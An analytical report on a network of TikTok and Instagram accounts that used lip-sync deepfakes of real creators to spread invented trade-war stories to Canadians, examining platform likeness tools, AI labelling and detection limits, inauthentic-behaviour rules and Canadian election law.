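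The operators would struggle to defend the copying because they used her footage as visuals for an unrelated speech, not to review or criticise it. US law also requires an uploader who formally disputes a copyright takedown to give a name and address, which an anonymous operator is unlikely to do.

Copyright also has limits. If someone else filmed the video, that person may own the rights. A claim covers only particular copies, so Jikh would have to identify all six reels, and the operators could then post another. Copyright does not cover an avatar that imitates a creator's face without copying any footage, although TikTok's likeness rule could apply.

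Meta has built tools that find some copies automatically. Campaign Middle East's *Meta cracks down on spam content copycats and impersonators on Facebook Reels* describes a system that protects creators' original Facebook reels. Pulse 2.0's *Meta* describes later changes that help creators find reposted videos and impersonating accounts, and report both from the same place. Hetherington's original was a TikTok, so unless she had also posted it on Facebook, a system that starts from Facebook reels would have had nothing to compare with Raven's video.

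These options work only if someone finds the fake first. Followers told Bennett about his, but a creator whose followers do not watch Canadian political videos might never find out.

### TikTok's likeness detection tool

The tool that TikTok launched globally on 20 November is meant to solve that problem. TikTok was testing it with some American creators by July, well before the McGill report, and the company presented the launch as preparation for elections in Italy, France, Greece and elsewhere in Europe in 2027. Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes* describes how the American version worked:

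1. A creator chose to join and proved their identity with an ID document and a live selfie scan. Jumio, an outside verification company, ran the check.
2. TikTok searched newly uploaded content for the creator's face.
3. It showed the creator any posts and accounts that seemed to match.
4. The creator reviewed them and reported those that used their image without permission.

TikTok told The Verge that it does not keep the ID documents and uses the facial data only to look for matches. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the global version also relies on an outside identity check and notifies people about suspicious videos or accounts.

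During the test, creators saw screens that described the tool as searching AI-generated content. If it searches only videos that TikTok has already recognised as AI-made, it would probably have missed most of this network, because TikTok had labelled only 4 per cent of the videos built on creators' footage.

If it searches every new upload, it should do much better, but the creator would have more to sort through, because the results could include interviews, fan edits and ordinary reposts.

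Reports of the launch differ on who can use the tool. Kitson mentions only politicians and government officials, and Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) also says it is aimed at politicians. A report by the news agency AFP adds accounts with many TikTok followers, and Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*, describes the tool as protection for creators. TikTok tested the tool on creators, so it probably has not excluded them all, but the rollout is gradual and politicians may get access first.

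Bennett is a likely candidate if most of his followers are on TikTok. A creator who is popular on YouTube but has a small TikTok account might not qualify, even though an operator can take footage from either platform. Hetherington and Jikh could join only if their TikTok audiences were large enough, and TikTok has not published a threshold.

The likeness rule protects private figures more strongly than public figures, because nobody may use their faces without consent, yet private figures are the least likely to have access to the tool. YouTube has already opened a similar tool to all adult users, so a follower requirement does not seem technically necessary.

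Even a creator with access would get no help with Instagram, where Raven posted. Because the American version checked new uploads, it also might not find fakes already online when the creator joined.

The tool would also do little for the politicians in the network's most popular story, about a "48-hour ultimatum". Donald Trump and Mark Carney are obvious candidates for access, but the story's videos made other people appear to state false claims about them. A search for Carney's face would not find a video in which a creator only talked about him.

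TikTok launched a separate checker that anyone can use without an account. It searches uploaded files for hidden watermarks and other data left by TikTok or by apps from its parent company, ByteDance, such as CapCut. A match could help a creator prove that a video is fake, but a video without one may still be fake, because the operators may have used another company's software.

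## AI disclosure rules and why the labels were missing

TikTok and Meta have rules on disclosing realistic AI video, and both add their own labels when they recognise it. Steel and colleagues found that the network's operators had not disclosed AI use on any of the 3,201 videos, and TikTok had labelled almost none of those built on creators' footage.

### What posters have to disclose

TikTok requires a clear label "when AI or editing is used to realistically depict people or scenes". This wording stayed the same when the guidelines were rewritten in September 2026. ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* quotes it from a copy saved just after the change, and ConductAtlas also has a copy from March with the same wording. The rule therefore applied to the network's TikTok videos throughout.

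The operators used AI for the script, the voice and the lip movements, but only the lip movements clearly required a label. *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) lists AI-written scripts and generic text-to-speech voices as exempt. Changing what someone says in a clip is not exempt. A generic AI voice reading an AI script over footage of a lake would need no label, but the same audio needs one when a real person appears to say it. If a poster omits the label, TikTok may add one, limit the video's reach or remove it.

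Meta's wording is looser. Its help page says that Meta "may require" a label on photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered, and Raven's reel had both kinds of content.

| | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What posters disclose | Realistic AI-made people or scenes, and edits that change what someone says or does | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, when Meta requires it |
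| What the company may label itself | Content from its own AI tools, files that carry data about their AI origin, and videos its software recognises | Content from its own AI tools, and other content it can identify as AI-made |
| What it removes even with a label | AI content that misleads about matters of public importance or harms individuals | Content that breaks another rule, such as those on hate speech, bullying or harmful misinformation |

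The last row matters most for this network. Videos that invent an ultimatum from the US president mislead people about a matter of public importance, so TikTok had grounds to remove them whether or not they were labeled.

Meta's misinformation rule is narrower. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) says the company removes falsehoods that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. A false story about cancelled defence contracts would probably not cause violence, and it would be hard to show that it interfered with a vote. Meta would need another reason to remove the reels, such as its ban on misleading identities.

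### Real faces and synthetic avatars

TikTok reportedly labelled 92 per cent of the network's synthetic avatar videos, but only 4 per cent of its lip-sync deepfakes, which were built on real footage.

These percentages measure TikTok's own detection, because the operators added no labels themselves. Outsiders can see from the label whether the poster, TikTok's detection software or one of TikTok's AI tools added it, according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025).

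The comparison depends on how accurately the researchers sorted the videos. Finding the original clip proves that a face is real, as it did for Hetherington, but proving that no original exists is harder. If the researchers took TikTok's label as a clue that a face was an avatar, the 92 per cent figure would be too high. TikTok might also have added some labels after the researchers checked. But these errors would have to be very large to explain a gap of 88 percentage points.

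The high rate for avatars also suggests that detection was only part of TikTok's problem. Each of those labels marked a realistic AI video that the poster had failed to disclose. TikTok's software was therefore detecting breaches of the disclosure rule, but every account in the network was still active on 11 November.

TikTok may treat a missing label as a minor lapse and add one itself, which makes sense when a person forgets once. But TikTok could have used the labels to pick out accounts for review if they repeatedly posted undisclosed AI videos about tariffs. It isn't clear how many of the network's accounts posted enough avatar videos to stand out.

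### How automatic labelling works

To detect AI content, platforms rely on data attached to a file, watermarks hidden in the picture or sound, and software that looks for signs of AI. Genuine footage with a redrawn mouth could escape all three. It is not known which software the operators used, so the following reasons for the missing labels are possibilities, not findings about these videos.

**Provenance data** is a record of how someone made a file. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An AI tool that follows the standard records in the file that it generated or edited the content, then adds a cryptographic signature so that any change to the record can be detected. TikTok began reading these records, called Content Credentials, in May 2024 so that it could label content made with other companies' tools (TikTok, 2024).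 It joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (ChannelX, *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*, 2026).

This works only if the record exists and survives until upload. A lip-sync program that doesn't follow the standard writes no record, and Hetherington's original video would have contained no declaration of AI use to copy. If a program does write one, an operator can remove it by recording the screen or exporting the video through an editor that drops the data. The signature exposes a forged record but not the deletion of one. TikTok acknowledges that such labels can disappear when people edit or re-upload content elsewhere.

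Invisible watermarks are faint patterns in the content itself, which makes them harder to remove. In November 2025 TikTok said it would add them to videos made with its own AI tools and to uploads with Content Credentials. A video made with another company's software and uploaded without credentials would not get a watermark. Only TikTok can read its watermarks, so they would not help Meta recognise a video that the operators copied from TikTok to Instagram.

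**Classifiers** are models trained on examples of real and AI-made media to estimate whether a new video is AI-made. They don't rely on records added by the software that made the video, so they can catch posters who remove every record. But a lip-sync deepfake contains little AI-made material for them to detect. In an avatar video, a generator produces the skin, hair and eyes, any of which may contain telltale patterns. In Raven's reel, only the lower face and mouth were generated. If the altered area filled 5 per cent of the frame, a classifier that averaged over the whole picture would take 95 per cent of its evidence from real footage. Compression would also blur some of the detail in the altered area.

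A classifier can also examine the mouth separately or check whether the lips match the speech, but lip-sync software redraws the mouth to match it. The synthetic voice might be easier to recognise, but TikTok allows generic AI voiceovers without a label, so labelling every video that has one would go well beyond its own rule.

False alarms also limit what a platform can do. If TikTok's classifier checked 10 million genuine videos and got 1 per cent wrong, TikTok would label 100,000 of them as AI-generated. A stricter threshold would reduce those mistakes but let through more of the subtle fakes.

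The gap between 4 and 92 per cent fits this account of classifiers, but provenance data could explain it too. The operators may have made their avatars with a tool that attaches credentials and their lip-sync deepfakes with one that doesn't. In that case, TikTok's classifiers alone might spot fewer than 92 per cent of the avatars.

TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos by November 2025, and C2PA put the figure at more than 3 billion items in July 2026. These totals don't show how well TikTok's detection works, because they leave out the AI videos that were never labelled.

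The loop in Raven's reel may have been easier to detect than the mouth. Even without the original clip, software could look for footage that runs forward and then backward. It would also pick up harmless looping effects, so a match would justify having someone look at the video but wouldn't prove it was a deepfake.

### What commenters noticed

According to a summary by Mon Carnet, a Quebec technology podcast, 6.3 per cent of commenters suspected a fake. That figure may overstate how many noticed a deepfake, because it includes people who called a video propaganda, and people can also say that about a real person's sincere opinion.

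The operators may also have deleted some comments that expressed doubt. Account holders can delete comments on their own videos, and these operators had an obvious reason to remove warnings.

Roughly one in ten commenters spoke to the narrator as a real person, which is better evidence that the deception worked on some viewers. But a viewer can believe the narrator is real and still reject what she says about tariffs.

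More than four in five commenters fell into neither group. Someone who writes only that Canada should retaliate may or may not think the speaker is real, so it would be wrong to count all of these commenters as fooled and report that 94 per cent of viewers believed the videos.

The researchers could learn more about the effect of labels by comparing comments on the network's labelled avatar videos with those on its unlabelled deepfakes. If commenters were more suspicious of the avatars, that would suggest labels help, although avatars may also just look less convincing.

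### The Oversight Board's decision on two deepfakes

Two months before the McGill report, Meta's Oversight Board criticised the company's handling of similar videos. The board is an outside body, funded by Meta, that reviews the company's content decisions. On 17 September it ordered Meta to remove two AI-generated videos from Facebook, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026).

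One falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland making inflammatory remarks about refugees. A user posted it in November 2025, in an album that drew more than 5,000 views. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer, and both appeals failed.

Meta defended leaving the video up, arguing that the fake quotation did not break its hate speech rule because it was about some refugees, not all of them. Its bullying policy bans "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private adults but not of adult public figures. Meta also decided against an AI label because the video seemed meant as comedy and was unlikely to pose "a particularly high risk" of deceiving the public about an important matter. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* reports that Meta also cited the video's low engagement.

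The board disagreed and found that the video broke the hate speech rule by linking refugees as a group to crime and sexual predation (Kitson, 2026, *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*). It also said that Meta should have applied its "high risk AI" label.

The other video showed a young Muslim woman who campaigns for better education about menstrual health. It used AI to make her appear to exercise in a ridiculous way and eat unhealthy food. The video was one of a series of fakes mocking her, some with tens of millions of views. The board ruled that it broke Meta's policy on bullying and harassment.

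Neither ruling requires Meta to remove the trade-war reels. The board based both removals on what the videos did to their targets, not simply on the use of AI to fake someone's speech. A reel in which Hetherington appears to discuss job losses neither attacks refugees nor mocks her.

The board's recommendations are more relevant. Kitson counts 12 across the two cases, nine of them in the councillor's case, while Constantin gives nine as the total. Several would have applied to this network:

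- Meta should use the high-risk label more widely and show labelled videos lower in people's feeds.
- It should put a warning screen in front of some AI-generated content.
- It should impose tougher penalties on accounts that repeatedly spread misleading AI content.
- Its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery should more clearly cover private people who appear to say or do things they did not.

Meta's reasons for not labelling the councillor's video would also be hard to apply to the trade-war reels. The reels were presented as serious commentary, and the network's Instagram accounts had drawn about 4 million plays. Under Meta's test, there is a good case that the reels needed a high-risk label.

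In an earlier decision about an AI-generated video, the Oversight Board told Meta to write separate rules for AI content and to use detection tools available across the industry. It also overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up without a high-risk label.

Meta had said in May that it would carry out the board's decision on the councillor's video. Removal orders are binding, but Meta can reject the policy recommendations if it responds within 60 days. The deadline was about 16 November, four days after the McGill report. A reply on the last day would have come too late to affect how Instagram treated the network while it was growing.

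### Whether a label would have been enough

Even a label alone would have given viewers a reason to doubt what they saw, and it might have protected the creators from some of the blame for opinions they never expressed. A platform can also label a video without deciding whether every claim in it is true, so labelling is faster than fact-checking.

Labels suit cases where viewers mainly need to know that AI was used. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that the board let a manipulated protest video stay up but said it should have had a high-risk label. About 100,000 people had seen the video. Meta's software had flagged it as possible misinformation, but fact-checkers never reviewed it because so many other posts were waiting. A label would at least have warned viewers in the meantime.

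An AI label on the trade-war videos would tell viewers that someone used AI, but not that Hetherington never spoke the words or that the ultimatum never happened. Many truthful videos use AI for part of the picture, so a viewer might assume that AI had only improved the lighting and still believe the speech. TikTok's label is also easy to miss because it sits below the caption.

The deepfake of Mark Carney announcing new car rules, which reached millions of people in 2025, had an AI label. It is only one video, and more people might have believed it without the label, but it shows that a false story can spread widely even with a label.

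EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organisations, argues that Meta should label AI content whenever there is a reasonable risk that it will mislead a significant part of the public, not only when the risk is particularly high. It also says that satire and distance from an election should not exempt a video. These changes would remove any doubt about whether the trade-war reels qualified for a label, but they would not help Meta find the reels, and a poster who wants to deceive people won't disclose the use of AI. In the case of the AI-generated Black women that the BBC investigated, Firstpost reports that the paid sites labelled the images as AI-generated but the Instagram accounts promoting them did not.

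Patchy labelling can mislead viewers who learn to expect a notice on AI videos, because they may take its absence as a sign that a video is real. That assumption would have been wrong for 96% of the network's lip-sync deepfakes on TikTok.

Ranking the videos lower would probably have done more than labelling them, because most of the network's audience seems to have come from recommendations. A warning screen would also have been harder to overlook than a label under the caption. But with either measure, fake videos of a creator giving a speech would have stayed up, and the operators could still have posted more. Removal was the better remedy for videos that used people's faces without consent to spread invented news, and TikTok's rules already provided for it.

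## Rules against fake networks and how this one fits them

The likeness and labelling rules apply to one video or account at a time. TikTok and Meta also have rules against fake networks, which let them remove a whole group of accounts for how the accounts work together, even if no single post breaks a rule. The trade-war network fits Meta's rule on inauthentic behaviour well. Whether it also counts as a covert influence operation under TikTok's rules depends on what the operators wanted, which is still unknown.

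### What each definition requires

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* standard defines inauthentic behaviour as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups that the same people control. Those people must aim to deceive Meta or its users, or to get around its other rules. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a "particularly sophisticated" version, in which false identities are central and the operators use "adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". If the operators and their target audience are in different countries, Meta calls it foreign interference, whether or not a government is involved.

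An earlier version of Meta's standard also required operators to pursue strategic objectives and "primarily seek to manipulate public debate" for their behaviour to count as coordinated. Meta has since dropped both conditions, so it no longer needs to establish a political motive.

TikTok still looks for one. Pegum (2024), in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, describes covert influence operations as networks of accounts that work together to mislead people or TikTok's systems and to influence public discussion of important social issues. Pegum, a TikTok executive, lists the evidence the company looks for:

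- The accounts are coordinating. One entity may run them, they may share devices, or they may be working together to spread the same narrative.
- They are misleading TikTok or its users, for instance by hiding their location or using fake personas.
- They are trying to manipulate public debate in order to affect a community's decisions, beliefs or opinions.

Accounts used to exploit elections and other sensitive subjects for profit meet this definition only if they satisfy all three criteria. TikTok removes the others under different rules, including those on spam.

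Pegum's explanation dates from December 2024, and TikTok has reissued its guidelines since. The definition has probably not changed. ConductAtlas' *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Influence Operations Prohibition* includes an automated summary of the September 2026 edition, and the only substantive changes it lists concern regulated goods.

TikTok needs less proof to apply its rules on spam and fake accounts. The practices Pegum lists as banned include using automation to register or run accounts in bulk, manipulating engagement to extend a post's reach, and inventing a person to mislead others. In its March 2023 guidelines, TikTok treated running accounts in bulk as spam in itself. It also banned networks that post similar content to steer people to a website, a business or another account.

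Meta's *Community Standards* (2026) include separate standards for spam, authentic identity and inauthentic behaviour, so an account can break more than one of them.

| Rule | Coordination | Deception | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: inauthentic behaviour | The same people control the network | About identity or origin, or to get around other rules | To deceive or avoid enforcement |
| Meta: coordinated inauthentic behaviour | The same people control the network | False identities are central, and operators try to evade detection or look authentic | No political aim needed |
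| TikTok: covert influence operation | Accounts work together | Accounts mislead TikTok or its users | To influence public discussion |
| TikTok: bulk accounts | One operator runs many accounts | Not needed | Not needed |
| TikTok: fake persona | Not needed | The account presents an invented person as real | To mislead others |

None of these rules requires Meta to identify the operator. Meta has to conclude that the same people control the accounts and, for foreign interference, must also know roughly where those people are.

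### Evidence of coordination

The best evidence is the invented "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump. CityNews counted it on 129 accounts, or 44 per cent of the network, but in only 161 videos, so at least 97 of those accounts must have posted it exactly once. That pattern looks more like distribution from a central source than the work of a few enthusiasts.

The 129 accounts' shared story is stronger evidence of coordination because it was invented. If they had covered a real tariff announcement, they could simply have been following the same news. But this ultimatum never happened, so the accounts must have shared a script, copied one another or taken the story from the same outside source.

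Copying is a serious alternative explanation because spammers have good reason to imitate a successful story. Videos telling this one averaged about 32,000 plays, compared with about 5,600 for the network's other videos. The six Andrei Jikh reels don't help settle the question because they all came from one account.

Pegum also cautions that inauthentic behaviour visible to outsiders is usually not part of a covert influence operation, because the networks behind such operations go to much greater lengths to hide the links between their accounts. The trade-war operators left those links visible by repeating captions and spelling mistakes, so by this rule of thumb they look more like spammers.

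The rule of thumb may be less reliable now that AI has made influence campaigns easy to run, because operators who can replace an account in minutes have little reason to hide its links to others. *Cheap Tricks*, by the network-analysis company Graphika, describes campaigns that prioritise quantity and mass targeting over quality, with repetitive, polarising content. Graphika also found that AI tools let such campaigns grow quickly.

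TikTok's own records could settle the matter by showing whether the accounts used the same devices. Meta could and would need to run the same check on the 36 Instagram accounts, because its definition requires common control. Meta's standard also lists coordinated inauthentic behaviour among the violations that require extra information or context to enforce, which a moderator looking at one reported reel would rarely have.

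### Evidence of deception

Deception is the easiest requirement to meet. The network's videos showed real creators giving speeches they never gave, and its narrators claimed to be Canadian or American while the operators were almost certainly outside North America.

Meta's current standard bans deception about an entity's identity or origin, which covers foreign operators posing as a local voice. An earlier version banned that conduct specifically. Meta might object that the accounts did not fully hide their origin, since Instagram labelled Raven as based in China. But Instagram added that label itself, and a viewer watching the reel in a feed might never see it. The narrator's borrowed face and familiar accent would suggest a different origin.

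It is less certain that the network was "particularly sophisticated", as Meta requires for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. False identities were central to it, and the operators used real faces to make the accounts look authentic. But they also looped short clips and pasted the same mistakes into many posts. Redrawing a mouth to match a new voice is technically impressive but requires only the right software.

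Meta could reasonably decide that the network was or was not coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and it could remove the accounts in both cases. Gleicher (2020), then Meta's head of security policy, wrote in *Inauthentic Behavior Report* that the company routinely acted against inauthentic behaviour that it did not classify as coordinated. If Meta did classify the network as coordinated, it would almost certainly also label it foreign interference, because the operators and their mainly Canadian audience were in different countries.

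### What the contradictory videos show

The Jikh reels make a political motive harder to establish. In the first of the six, Jikh appears to say that Canada's economy is "collapsing even faster than previously thought", but in another he appears to say that Canada is building a future beyond the United States.

A more conventional influence campaign promotes one message. Graphika's *Tariff Tirade* describes more than 1,000 accounts on X that used fake personas and stolen content to influence discussion of the US–China trade war and global tariffs. They consistently presented Trump's tariffs as American economic self-harm. Some focused on Canada, Britain and Japan, which they portrayed as standing up to bullying from Washington. Anyone reading those posts could work out what the operators wanted people to believe, which is much harder to do with the six Jikh reels.

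Still, the two messages contradict each other less than they seem to. A viewer could believe that tariffs are wrecking Canada's economy and conclude that the country needs new trading partners. An operator who wanted to stir up conflict could also use both, since the gloomy reel might turn Canadians against their own government and the defiant one might turn them against the United States. Steel and colleagues similarly say that falsehoods across the network set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other.

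But divisive content is weak evidence that its maker wanted to divide people. Angry and frightening videos attract viewers, so an operator who cared only about views might produce the same material. For example, Lavigne and colleagues found that pages in the earlier Facebook network used one template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. The pages made money from advertising, which gave their owners a reason to publish whatever drew readers on either side.

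The trade-war network had no visible income, but that doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Platforms' payment schemes generally require a minimum following, and most of these accounts were new and had few followers. The operators may have hoped to earn money later.

### Which purpose fits best

Earlier cases and the operators' own conduct help to weigh the three purposes that Steel and colleagues suggest.

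A desire for political influence would explain the operators' choice of subject. They invented an ultimatum from a US president during tense trade talks and directed it mainly at Canadians, which goes well beyond reposting popular news. But they took no consistent position, which counts against this explanation.

Audience building has a precedent in which the operators also had no obvious income. *Farming Facebook* (2022), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, investigated a network that copied articles likely to appeal to pro-Trump and conspiracy-minded Americans but ran no ads on its websites. ISD suggested, while calling this speculation, that the operators might be growing Facebook pages and groups to sell once they were large enough.

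The business of selling accounts depends on followers, which the trade-war accounts lacked. An operator growing accounts for sale would also do better to post the strongest videos on a few of them, but this operator spread even the ultimatum story across more than a hundred.

If the operators were testing a production system, they might have kept adding accounts to check whether it worked at a larger scale. Giving Jikh six scripts would also be an easy way to compare the scripts, because the face and background stay the same. The weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost anything the operators could have posted. A test also hardly needs thousands of videos, unless the operators were testing how long the platforms would take to notice.

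These purposes can overlap. A company that sells political influence might build a system, test it on a subject that reliably draws attention, and then show the results to possible clients. On the public evidence, a trial or a commercial service seems somewhat more likely than a campaign for a fixed political goal. Either would explain the contradictory scripts, the rapid growth and the neglect of followers. But the evidence is too thin for much confidence, and a single payment record could overturn this conclusion.

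The network's purpose makes little difference under Meta's current rules, because deceiving users about who is speaking counts as inauthentic behaviour whether the operator is a propagandist or a software developer. Under TikTok's rules, the purpose determines whether the network was an influence operation.

TikTok would need evidence beyond the videos to classify the operators as running an influence operation, such as a link to a known operation or a political client. It could argue that anyone who invents a threat from a foreign president is trying to mislead viewers about a public issue, whatever else they hope to gain. But that argument would make nearly every political spammer an influence operator, and Pegum distinguishes spammers from influence operators partly by their strategic goals.

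TikTok could remove the accounts even without such evidence. Its ban on fake personas probably covers personas like Raven, and its ban on bulk accounts may cover the whole network if one operator ran it. ConductAtlas' *Fake Engagement and Deceptive Behavior Prohibition* also records a general ban on accounts that mislead or manipulate the platform. The rule on steering people elsewhere fits less well, because these accounts had no visible business to promote.

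### What the classification changes

The classification may make little practical difference for the accounts that the researchers found, because an operator loses the account whether it is treated as spam or as part of an inauthentic network. When Meta identifies an inauthentic network, it removes the fake accounts and pages directly involved. It can leave up genuine groups that the operators infiltrated, and the accounts of real people in them. TikTok also removes spam accounts, along with the videos they posted, according to its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

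The difference is how hard the company looks for the network's other accounts. TikTok has full-time teams that investigate influence operations, with specialists in threat intelligence, security, law enforcement and data science. They follow up outside leads and sometimes work with intelligence companies. Such an investigation could find accounts that share a device with Raven's operators even if they use none of the same captions.

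TikTok also watches for influence networks that try to return. By early December 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 new networks that year and removed over 70,000 accounts under its influence rules. Tens of thousands of those accounts belonged to operators trying to come back. In September 2024 alone, TikTok reported removing 9,743 accounts linked to networks it had already disrupted.

Those figures show that returning is common and that TikTok can recognise many of the returning accounts. That ability would be valuable against operators who had so few followers to lose. Spammers who open new accounts after a ban also break TikTok's rules, but Pegum describes this continued monitoring only for influence networks.

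TikTok's statement doesn't make clear which approach it took. In reporting the statement, CTV News uses the word "network", which could describe either a group of spam accounts or an influence operation.

### Whether the companies have reported the network

A network that TikTok classifies as an influence operation should eventually appear in its public disclosures. In 2024, TikTok began reporting these takedowns separately from its quarterly enforcement report, according to The Boston Globe (2024). A spokesperson said the new reports could come out closer to the time of each takedown. By September 2025, TikTok (2025) described the disclosures as monthly.

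TikTok's earlier reports listed how the company had detected each network, how many accounts and followers the network had, and where TikTok believed the operators were. For example, its *Community Guidelines Enforcement* report for late 2023 placed one network in Venezuela and Panama and identified Panamanians as its target. A similar entry for the trade-war accounts would show how many TikTok had removed and give a firmer location for the operators than their sleeping hours can.

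The 257 accounts in the McGill report are enough to qualify as a network, since in September 2024 TikTok disrupted one with just 42 accounts that targeted political debate in Germany. It is unclear whether TikTok has listed the trade-war network. If TikTok treated the accounts as spam, it would probably count them only in its overall totals, and the public would learn nothing more about them.

Meta publishes its findings about coordinated networks in its Adversarial Threat Reports. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the report for the first half of 2026 came out on 11 March. That was almost five months before the trade-war network's first recorded post, so the report cannot cover the Instagram accounts. It does cover influence networks from Russia, Iran and China, which Meta ranks as the three leading foreign sources.

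Meta might include the Instagram accounts in a later report, but if it doesn't, that would not prove it left them up. Meta shares its findings "whenever possible" and warns that its reports do not cover everything it removes. It would have even less reason to mention the accounts if it judged them inauthentic but not coordinated.

### TikTok's fight against spam

This network was very small compared with the number of fake accounts TikTok removes. 黃 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news site, in *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統*, that TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts worldwide in the first three months of 2026. That averages 257 accounts about every 23 seconds.

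The comparison shows how easily a small network can be overlooked, but it doesn't measure how well TikTok finds networks like this one. A company can reach such totals by catching crude bots that register by the thousand. Finding accounts that show a human face and post less than once a day is a different problem, and removal totals don't count the fake accounts TikTok missed.

Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, reports separate US figures for April to June. TikTok removed 14.6 million fake accounts and stopped another 64.8 million spam accounts from being created. Hutchinson notes that the rise from the previous quarter could mean spammers were more active or TikTok got better at detecting them.

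The American figures may not cover Canada, because they come from TikTok USDS Joint Venture, a separate company that took over as the US provider in January 2026. It is also unclear which company would count the removal of the trade-war accounts, which had followers in both countries but were run from outside both. Canadians therefore can't use the American totals to judge how well TikTok protects them.

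TikTok's planned system for detecting AI-generated political spam is more relevant here. The company said in July that it would test the system, Southern reported. 黃 describes it as an upgrade for subjects where such spam could damage public trust or social welfare, including current affairs. Videos about tariffs and a presidential ultimatum would fall well within that range.

The test may have started too late to catch the network early. On 1 October, 79 days after the announcement, TikTok still expected to begin testing in the coming weeks, according to the Taiwanese article published that day. The trade-war accounts had been posting for 55 days by then. But the article is a round-up of TikTok's policies, so it may have repeated older wording or referred only to plans for Taiwan.

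Even a system that was already running might have missed these accounts if it first had to recognise their lip-sync deepfakes as AI-made.

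## How Canada responded, and what its law requires of platforms

TikTok acted against the network under its own rules. Canadian law in force in November 2026 does not appear to have required either company to find, label or remove the videos. The federal government had already passed a law against some political deepfakes, introduced a bill on social media and promised money for a unit that tracks foreign disinformation. None of these measures would have forced the companies to remove the videos, although the bill could eventually require labels on similar ones.

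### Official statements

No federal minister, opposition party, election authority or parliamentary committee is known to have commented publicly on the network, nor is Global Affairs Canada (the foreign ministry). Officials may have contacted the researchers or the companies privately, and a brief remark in a committee or a local interview would be easy to miss.

The three federal measures all came before the network's first recorded post on 7 August, though readers could take them for a response because Serapio lists them soon after describing the McGill findings. The government announced the money on 26 March and introduced the social media bill on 10 June. The election law received royal assent, the last step in passing a Canadian law, on 18 June.

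In the Government of Canada's (2026) March announcement, Steven MacKinnon, the minister responsible for democratic institutions, promised to stay "vigilant against threats every day—not just during election periods". The trade-war network was a test of that promise because it grew when no federal election was under way.

An Ontario cabinet minister had asked for a much broader law. Fox (2026), in *Ontario cabinet minister calls for ‘all-out ban on AI deepfakes and impersonations’*, reported the appeal to the federal government on 12 August, five days after the network's first recorded post and three months before anyone exposed it. Such a ban could protect creators as well as politicians, but it would outlaw much harmless video unless it made exceptions for satire, film dubbing and people who agree to the use of their faces.

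Journalists paid the report more attention than officials did. On 13 November the radio station 98.5 Montréal discussed it on its afternoon show. About a week later Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, ran a story on Canadian influencers and deepfakes. White (2026) lists the story in *Le star-système québécois visé par deux réseaux de désinformation vietnamiens*, published in a media newsletter. It is unclear whether the story concerns the same accounts. Its headline mentions deepfakes "aux États-Unis" (in the United States), but Steel and colleagues concluded that the network's operators were almost certainly outside North America.

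White's newsletter also lists a Radio-Canada story about two Vietnamese disinformation networks that targeted Quebec celebrities. No public evidence connects those networks to the trade-war accounts, whose active hours fit Vietnam but also many other countries.

### The Strong and Free Elections Act

The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) amends federal election law. It is now an offence to create or distribute an image or voice imitation that people are likely to mistake for a protected person's real image or voice, if the aim is to mislead. The offence also covers an audio recording that "falsely represents anything said by" a protected person. Someone who can show that the material was obviously parody or satire does not commit the offence.

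On the day of royal assent, the Government of Canada said the law targets "sophisticated deepfakes of electoral actors". It mainly protects party leaders, candidates, people seeking a nomination or a party leadership, and election officials. Ashley Hetherington and Andrei Jikh are not in any of these groups, and nothing suggests that Cole Bennett is. A deepfake of Mark Carney would qualify, even outside an election campaign, because he leads a federal party. But the network's typical video showed a creator talking about politicians.

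The ultimatum story comes closest to the offence. It used creators' faces to claim falsely that Carney had cancelled US defence contracts. If a narrator also made up a quotation from Carney, a prosecutor could argue that the soundtrack was a recording that misrepresented his words. A court would probably reject that argument, because the offence is about impersonation. If it applied to every false quotation, it would cover podcasters and newsreaders whom nobody could mistake for the prime minister.

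Two other rules in the Act also fit the trade-war deepfakes poorly. One prohibits knowingly spreading false information about election activities or the voting process to disrupt an election or affect its result, but a lie about tariffs does not concern how, when or where to vote.

The rule on foreign influence is a closer match. It bars foreign individuals and organisations from unduly influencing voters in federal elections, and the Act treats spending money to directly promote or oppose a party, its leader or a candidate as undue influence. The operators may have paid for AI tools or accounts, so a video that attacked Carney by name could conceivably break this rule, though one that only complained about job losses would not. However, none of the autumn's four votes was a Canadian federal election.

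The Act's deepfake offence targets people who make or spread fakes, and it doesn't set a deadline for platforms to remove them. TikTok and Meta distribute videos, but a company that unknowingly hosts a fake has no intent to mislead. Even a company that ignores a complaint may be careless without intending to mislead anyone.

Platforms may not sell advertising space to foreign entities for partisan or election messages. Under the *Canada Elections Act*, a platform also commits an offence if it fails to publish a required registry of partisan and election ads. The network does not appear to have bought any advertising, so these duties would not have applied.

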